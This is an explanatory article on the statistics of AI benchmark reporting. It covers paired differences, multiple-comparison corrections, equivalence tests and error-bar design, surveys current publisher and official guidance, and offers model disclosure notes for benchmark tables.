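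The problem has no solution once we add a fourth model, A′, that closely resembles A. If every score has a standard error of 3.2 points, and the correlation is 0.95 within each similar pair and 0.3 between models from different pairs, a gap of 2 points is significant between A and A′ or between B and B′. For any other two models, the gap must be 7.4 points. For the overlap rule to work, the bars for A and A′ must extend a total of 2 points towards each other, and so must the bars for B and B′, so the four lengths add up to 4 points. But the lengths for A and B must also total 7.4 points, as must those for A′ and B′, so the same four lengths would have to add up to 14.8.

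According to Wang, Chatbot Arena combines each model's comparisons against all the others, while the coding benchmark CRUXEval compares every model with one fixed reference. Both methods are compromises that lose information about particular pairs. Wang suggests plotting the standard error of the difference for every pair of models to see whether one typical value is accurate enough, as it is on many benchmarks.

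Readers of a category table compare scores both across models and across categories. If the 70% and 78% are two models' scores on the same law questions, the 8-point gap is significant before correction. If they are one model's scores in law and physics, the error bars look the same, but the gap has a p-value of 0.07 because the questions are different and the errors are independent.

### Equivalent and plausibly equivalent

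After the Bonferroni correction, the interval for B's lead in law runs from −1.4 to 17.4 points. The data don't rule out a gap of zero, but they fit a lead of 16 points equally well, because the observed lead of 8 points is halfway between them. A report that calls the two models "plausibly equivalent" because the interval includes zero could, by the same standard, call B plausibly 16 points better.

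Calling the models equivalent is a stronger claim, because it requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, say 3 points, then tests separately whether the data rule out a lead of 3 points or more for B and for A. The evaluator can call the models equivalent only if the data rule out both leads.

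Running both tests at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and 3, because that interval leaves 5% on each side. Running two tests doesn't require a correction. As *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains, both tests must succeed, and the chance that both do can't exceed the chance that a given one does.

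In the law example, the 90% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.1 points, so the models fail the equivalence test by a wide margin. That doesn't prove the difference is important, because the lower end is just below 3 points and a lead too small to matter remains barely possible.

With only 200 questions, A and B would have failed a test of whether they are within 3 points of each other, even if they had scored exactly the same. If they still disagreed on about 40 questions, the 90% interval would be about plus or minus 5 points, which is wider than the 3-point margin. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good models are within that margin, an evaluator would need about 1,900 questions in the category, or 38,000 for a benchmark with 20 such categories.

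The number of questions needed to show that two models are equivalent depends mainly on how often one is right and the other wrong. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this for models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. On MMLU, typically only one of the two models, the compressed one or its original, was right on 14% of questions. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 questions, and within 1 point four times as many.

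Singh describes these figures as giving an 80% chance of success for equally good models, but the formula gives only about 60%. It accounts for chance pushing the observed gap too far from zero in one direction, but this can happen in either direction. An 80% chance requires nearly 40% more questions, or about 3,000 for MMLU with a 2-point margin.

People often claim equivalence without testing it. Singh examined 16 such claims about compressed models and found that none came with a numerical margin stated in advance. Many may be true, but readers can't check them against a standard the developer had set.

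Choosing the margin takes some judgment. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points. For category scores, a sensible margin might be the smallest gap that would change which model a customer buys.

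An evaluator who chooses the equivalence margin after seeing the data can always find one that passes. For A and B in law, any margin above 13.1 points would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins of this kind but calls them "exclusion bounds" instead of evidence of equivalence. A reader can still conclude from the 13.1-point bound that a lead of 15 points is unlikely, but not that the models are equal.

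Two models with equivalent accuracy can also behave differently. Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline on a task. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

### Overlap does not create tied groups

Suppose a third model, C, scores 86% on the same 200 questions, with a 95% interval from 81.2% to 90.8%. C's interval overlaps B's, which ends at 83.7%, and B's overlaps A's, which ends at 76.4%. But C's interval is well above A's. Overlap therefore can't mean a tie, because A would then be tied with B and B with C, even though C is clearly better than A.

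Overlap is not transitive, so it can't be used to sort models into separate tied groups. B's interval overlaps those of both A and C, but A's and C's don't overlap each other. A chart that puts A and B in one band and C in the next suggests a difference between B and C that the intervals don't establish. Putting all three in one band hides the 16-point gap between A and C.

The difficulty remains even with better tests. With paired differences and a Bonferroni correction for all 60 gaps between the three models in 20 categories, the gap between A and C is significant, but the gaps between A and B and between B and C are not. Rank intervals can represent this result because they can overlap.

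Equivalence within a margin isn't transitive. Two models that are each within 3 points of a third can be 6 points apart. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares eight models whose scores were close to the maximum, therefore tests all 28 pairs for equivalence within 5 points instead of comparing each model with a single reference.

### How correction creates apparent ties

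Correction is meant to prevent false claims that models differ, but it also widens the intervals, so readers who treat overlap as a tie are more likely to wrongly conclude that models are the same. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories, A's interval in law runs from 60.2% to 79.8% and B's from 69.1% to 86.9%. The correction increases the overlap from 4 points to almost 11 without changing the scores.

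The effect is dramatic over a whole table. Suppose B is truly 10 points better than A in all 20 categories, with 200 questions in each, scores around 70% and a correlation of 0.5. This is how many of the 20 real differences each rule would find on average:

| Rule | Real differences found out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Paired test | 17.4 |
| Paired test with Bonferroni | 10.5 |
| 95% intervals don't overlap | 4.0 |
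| Bonferroni intervals don't overlap | 0.03 |

Almost every table of Bonferroni intervals would show overlap in all 20 categories. A reader who concluded that the models are equally good would be wrong in every category. This error comes from treating overlap as a test of whether the models differ, and the intervals' simultaneous guarantee would still hold.

In a correct analysis of equivalence, correcting for multiple comparisons makes equivalence harder to claim, not easier. If a report lists the categories in which two models are equivalent, a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories replaces each 90% interval with a 99.5% interval, which is wider and so less likely to fit within the equivalence margin. A claim that the models are equivalent in every category needs no correction, and neither does a claim that one model wins in every category.

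### How people read error bars

Researchers also misread error bars. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to move two means until they were just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many researchers didn't know how error bars relate to significance. They also didn't adequately distinguish confidence intervals from one-standard-error bars, or recognize that paired data need different treatment. Readers of benchmark charts can easily make the same mistakes.

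Correll and Gleicher tested whether other designs work better. They showed 96 online participants pairs of means and asked which candidate, city or fund would come out ahead. Some participants saw bar charts with error bars, while others saw box plots, violin plots (which are widest at the most likely values) or gradient plots (which fade out beyond the 95% interval).

The bar charts made people slightly more confident in their predictions (5.21 on a seven-point scale, versus 5.02 to 5.07 for the other designs). When the difference was not significant, confidence averaged 4.42 with bar charts and 4.15 with the others. People using bar charts also predicted larger differences. These effects are small, and Correll and Gleicher acknowledge that they didn't test whether the designs change real decisions.

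Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, looked for sudden drops in confidence as results cross the significance threshold. They asked 113 researchers how confident they were that a drug had an effect, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary interval plots, confidence fell by an estimated 0.29 when the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.06. The estimated drop was 0.15 with gradient or violin plots. Plain text that gave the p-value and the interval also produced a smaller drop than ordinary interval plots.

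This study is most relevant to a chart that shows the gap between two models and marks zero, because its participants compared one estimate with a fixed value. When another 37 researchers compared two separate groups, their confidence did not clearly drop at the threshold for any design. Helske and colleagues caution that this might be due to the small sample. The lack of a clear drop also doesn't mean that the participants read the separate intervals correctly, since a reader can be consistently too cautious without any sudden change in confidence.

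Animation is another option. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar showed people a series of possible results drawn from the estimated distributions, so viewers could judge how reliable an ordering was by counting how often one value came out ahead. Benchmark readers want to know something similar, but an animation of two models would have to draw their scores jointly to preserve the correlation between them. Drawing them separately would make B's lead in law look less reliable than it is.

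Arawjo proposes a version of the gradient plot for AI evaluations. The 95% interval is solid, and the colour fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. In a category table, the ends of the 99.75% Bonferroni interval fall within the faded region, so a reader can see roughly how much difference the correction makes, an advantage Arawjo doesn't mention. But if the plot shows each model's score instead of the gap between models, it has the same problem with paired data as an ordinary error bar.

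## What benchmark reports should tell their readers

Readers can avoid most of these mistakes if they know how the publisher computed the intervals, but charts seldom show this. Error bars look the same whether they extend one standard error or two, and whether or not the publisher widened them to correct for multiple comparisons across 20 categories.

### What publishers show now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs some benchmarks itself and plots each score with an error bar of plus or minus one standard error. It correctly calls this a confidence interval, but the confidence level is only about 68%. In a table of 20 categories, about six such intervals would miss their true values on average, compared with one for 95% intervals. Arawjo found that AI labs also mostly use one-standard-error bars in their own charts.

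One of Epoch's examples also shows that an error bar can leave out differences in evaluation settings. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Both scores come from the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings, such as the prompt.

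Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. The company, which tests models independently, publishes the weights and the number of tasks and attempts, so readers can work out how imprecise a category score might be. The science category combines 70 terminal tasks with 40 CritPt problems, weighted three to two. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for a science score is at most plus or minus 9.4 points. For coding, which combines sets of 132 and 66 tasks, the limit is 7.0 points.

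Artificial Analysis also explains how its finer breakdowns overlap. In one of its evaluations, each of the 657 office tasks belongs to a single business domain, such as finance or sales, but can involve several apps and count towards the score for each. A lucky draw of tasks can therefore raise several app scores at once, while the domain scores have separate errors.

Some evaluators have no intervals to explain because their software doesn't compute any. Arawjo gives Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo as examples. Another tool, LLM Comparator, displays 95% intervals without a description of how it computes them.

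### How recent papers report many results

*Mind the Gap* (Gui, 2026) tests whether AI models notice what else in an image must change when someone edits its text. If a poster's discount changes, for example, the price should change too. Without hints, four models found 14% of the required changes in the hardest of 19 subtypes and 87% in the easiest. Gui plots a 95% interval for each subtype but treats the order of the middle subtypes as exploratory, because several have 21 or fewer examples and their intervals overlap.

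Gui considers the two extremes robust, and a rough calculation supports this. Even if we count the four models' answers to each example as one observation and assume the hardest subtype has only 14 examples, the fewest in any subtype, the gap is about six standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for all 171 pairs of subtypes would require 3.6. The size of the gap is less certain. Gui reports that recall varies 6.3-fold across the subtypes and labels this figure exploratory. It compares the highest and lowest of 19 noisy results, so it probably exaggerates the true range.

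The time-series paper *Decoupling Perception from Description* mentions its correction in the abstract, next to the main claim, so readers who stop there still learn that the claim accounts for multiple comparisons. The abstract reports that the new model scores 0.283 on tasks with several variables, against 0.173 and 0.203 for two general-purpose models, and that its lead remains significant in Holm-corrected paired tests against every baseline.

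Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations…*, report results with and without correction. They asked three models to predict how 340 people had answered two survey questions about vaccines, and tested whether changes to the prompt improved the predictions. Of 24 differences in agreement with the real answers, ten had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Seven of the ten remained significant after a correction for the false discovery rate, and five after a Bonferroni correction.

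In Huang and Lee's paper, one prompt change raised agreement on the same question in all three models, and all three intervals excluded zero. For Gemini 3 Flash, the interval ran from 0.013 to 0.134, but the p-value after the false discovery rate correction was 0.054, just above the significance threshold. The abstract therefore claims the improvement for two models and says that the third result didn't survive correction. Huang and Lee also tell readers that they judged the models against a statistical benchmark by paired intervals, "not by the overlap" of the bars in the chart.

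Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, come closest to complete disclosure. They tested whether irrelevant changes, such as the order of two texts, affect AI systems that judge writing. They call their 95% intervals pointwise and explain that they clustered items that share source material. They also define a primary family of 369 tests and a secondary family of 1,656, and describe the subgroup results without testing them.

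They report using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method to control the false discovery rate, so readers can see this choice even if they disagree with it. The method works under any dependence between tests. For 369 tests, its thresholds are about 6.5 times stricter than those of the more common Benjamini–Hochberg method.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until the end of March. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

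The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. These figures match the Wilson interval, which is a good choice for so few questions. The guidance doesn't mention multiple comparisons or paired differences.

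The Institute then compares this model with one that scores 87 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think either is better. That conclusion is fair for 100 questions, but the reasoning fails on a larger test. If the models scored 83% and 87% on 1,000 questions, their intervals would still overlap slightly, but even an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference.

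*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, contains recommendations agreed by ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, but the interpretation of results is outside its scope. It also recommends measuring the parts of a skill separately, which produces more category scores, but its recommendations don't mention multiple comparisons.

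The International Network also calls preregistration best practice, and a plan written before testing is a natural place to name the family. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and 20–30% for the final score. A category of 200 questions would then have about 50 for the final score. For a score of 70%, the 95% interval would be plus or minus 12.7 points, or 19.6 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 categories. The Network adds that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentages, so evaluators should check that number for each category.

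Reporting standards for particular fields are more specific about single intervals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers chemical and biological evaluations in AI developers' reports, requires a measure of uncertainty, the confidence level of any interval and, for full credit, the number of runs. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), for software engineering, adds the sampling procedure. A developer could meet all these requirements without telling readers whether the intervals are pointwise or simultaneous.

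### What a report can disclose

The missing information fits in a few lines. Here is what a publisher could write for models A and B with 20 categories:

| Disclosure | Example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| What the intervals cover | "Chance in the choice of questions and in the models' answers, but not the prompt wording" | Which errors could be larger than the interval suggests |
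| The guarantee | "95%, pointwise" | Whether to expect misses among the 20 |
| The family | "The 20 gaps between A and B, all shown here" | How many comparisons the correction allows for |
| Clusters and repeats | "40 legal cases with five questions each, and three attempts per question, averaged" | How much independent evidence there is |
| Paired differences | "B leads in law by 8 points (1.9 to 14.1)" | Whether the data separate the two models |
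| Categories named in advance | "Law and medicine, in a plan posted before testing" | Which results the evaluator didn't pick for their scores |

The choice between pointwise and simultaneous intervals causes the most argument, but it is the easiest for readers to reverse. If a report clearly labels which type it uses and computes the intervals with the ordinary formula, a reader can multiply a pointwise half-width by 1.54 to get the Bonferroni half-width for 20 categories.

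Readers can't recover the clusters, the paired differences or the choices made in advance from a table of scores. A publisher with room for only a few disclosures should include these before a second set of intervals. A dated public plan lets readers check which choices were made in advance. The publisher should also say how many versions of the model it tested, since the best of 27 private variants needs a larger correction than a single entry.

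The publisher should also state in the first line of the table whether the interval covers only the questions on the test or the wider pool of similar questions. If an AI judge graded the answers, the publisher should say whether the interval accounts for the judge's errors.

### Printing both widths and correcting the headlines

A publisher who doesn't want to choose between pointwise and simultaneous intervals can print both. The law score would appear as 70%, with a pointwise interval of 63.6% to 76.4% and a simultaneous one of 60.2% to 79.8%. A chart could draw the narrower interval as a thick line and the wider one as a thin line. Readers with one category in mind can use the pointwise interval, while those scanning all the categories for surprises can use the simultaneous one.

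Showing both uncorrected and corrected intervals adds little clutter to an ordinary chart but doubles the number of ranges in a table. Printing one width and a multiplier saves space, but it doesn't work for every interval. For a score of 99% on 200 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 96.4% to 99.7%, and the version corrected for 20 categories runs from 93.9% to 99.8%. The lower side grows much more than the upper side, so no single multiplier converts the first interval into the second.

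A bigger problem is that people can choose whichever width suits them. A developer can cite the narrow interval where its model wins and the wide one where it loses, then call the loss a tie. Reporting both widths is therefore useful only if the publisher says in advance which claims each one supports.

Correcting only the headline claims keeps the table simple. Suppose a developer announces wins in three categories, and the gap in each has a standard error of 3.24 points. If the developer named those three before testing, a Bonferroni correction for three gives intervals of plus or minus 7.8 points. If it chose them because they looked best, the correction still has to cover all 20 categories, which gives intervals of plus or minus 9.8 points. Without a record of when the categories were chosen, readers should assume that the developer chose them after seeing the results.

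This approach leaves the other 17 rows uncorrected, and someone will quote them. Labeling them exploratory is honest and helps careful readers, but the label is easily lost when a journalist copies one number. The warning works better as part of the result, as in Huang and Lee's abstract.

### Releasing question-level scores

If the publisher releases the score for each question, readers can choose their own family of comparisons and compute the paired differences they need. The file should contain an identifier for each question, its category and cluster, the model, the attempt and the score. Nine models that each answer 4,000 questions once produce 36,000 scores, which fit easily in a spreadsheet.

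A printed table can do part of this job. If every answer is right or wrong and the questions are independent, two counts are enough for each category: the number *b* of questions that only B got right, and the number *c* that only A got right. The standard error of B's lead is then

$$SE_{B-A} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of questions. In the law example, *b* is 28, *c* is 12 and *n* is 200, which gives 3.1 points. Two models and 20 categories need only 40 such counts. With nine models there are 36 pairs and 1,440 counts, so a file is more practical.

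Publishers have good reasons to withhold benchmark questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends keeping part of every benchmark private, because developers may otherwise train models on it. Epoch AI publishes detailed logs for most benchmarks it runs. For FrontierMath, however, it publishes logs for only ten public questions, and for MATH Level 5 it publishes none because of copyright discussions. A file of scores with arbitrary identifiers contains no questions or answers, so publishing it avoids both the training and copyright problems.

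Without seeing the text, outsiders can't use such a file to check whether the grading was right or whether the publisher clustered the questions sensibly. They can also search the file for a flattering comparison and publish only that one, which creates a new family of comparisons whose size nobody else knows. But people already do this by eye with printed tables, and with the file, others can at least rerun the whole set of comparisons. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the test and of any AI judge, so they should already have done most of the work of making a score file.

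### A note for pointwise intervals

A publisher who leaves the intervals uncorrected could print this beneath the table for A and B:

> Each score is the share of 200 questions that the model answered correctly. The range beside it is a 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in the choice of questions and in the model's answers. We did not widen the intervals to account for the number of categories, so on average about one of each model's 20 intervals will miss the true value. If you pick out a category because its score looks striking, its interval is less reliable than 95%. Two models whose intervals overlap may or may not be equally good. The "paired difference" column compares them by giving the gap between their scores on the same questions, with its own 95% interval.

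Reporting the number of questions in each category lets readers check the width of the error bars and notice categories that are too small. Stating the confidence level and the sources of chance included makes it clear that the bars don't show one standard error and don't account for how results might change with other prompts.

The note gives the expected number of misses instead of the word "pointwise", which many readers won't know. It leaves out the 64% chance of at least one miss because that figure assumes independent errors. The warning about striking scores is for readers who choose a row after seeing the results. A publisher who highlights the largest lead should give a wider interval for it rather than rely on the warning.

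The sentence on overlap describes the models as ones that "may be" equal because the separate intervals aren't enough to determine whether they are. The last sentence refers readers to the interval for the gap. The intervals in that column are also pointwise, so the publisher should correct them for multiple comparisons before using them to list the categories where B wins.

### A note for simultaneous intervals

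For the wider intervals, the note has to explain a different guarantee:

> These intervals are about one and a half times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals. If we repeated the test many times with new questions, all 20 of a model's intervals would contain their true values at least 95% of the time. You can therefore pick out any one of a model's categories after seeing the results and still rely on its interval. The 95% applies separately to A's scores, B's scores and the differences between them. When two models' intervals overlap, the models could plausibly be equally good, but the overlap does not show that they are. The "paired difference" column is the one to use for comparing them, and we widened its 20 intervals in the same way.

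The note begins with the width of the intervals because readers who compare this table with another laboratory's might otherwise think that the test was less precise. The sentence about repeating the test describes how often the method succeeds, not the probability that this particular table is free of errors, which readers might wrongly take to be 95%. The extra width lets readers pick any category, and few would work that out from the word "simultaneous".

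The sentence that names the three sets defines the family. The table has 60 intervals: 20 for A, 20 for B and 20 for the differences. If each set has its own 95% guarantee, the chance that at least one of the 60 intervals misses its true value could be as high as 15%. To cover the whole table at 95%, the publisher would need a Bonferroni multiplier of 3.34 instead of 3.02, which widens the law interval from plus or minus 9.8 points to plus or minus 10.8. This small increase in width is worthwhile if readers are likely to search all three columns.

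The warning about overlap matters more here because wider intervals overlap more often. The paired column shows how large the gap between the models could be and whether it could be zero. A publisher who wants to call the models equivalent still needs an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.
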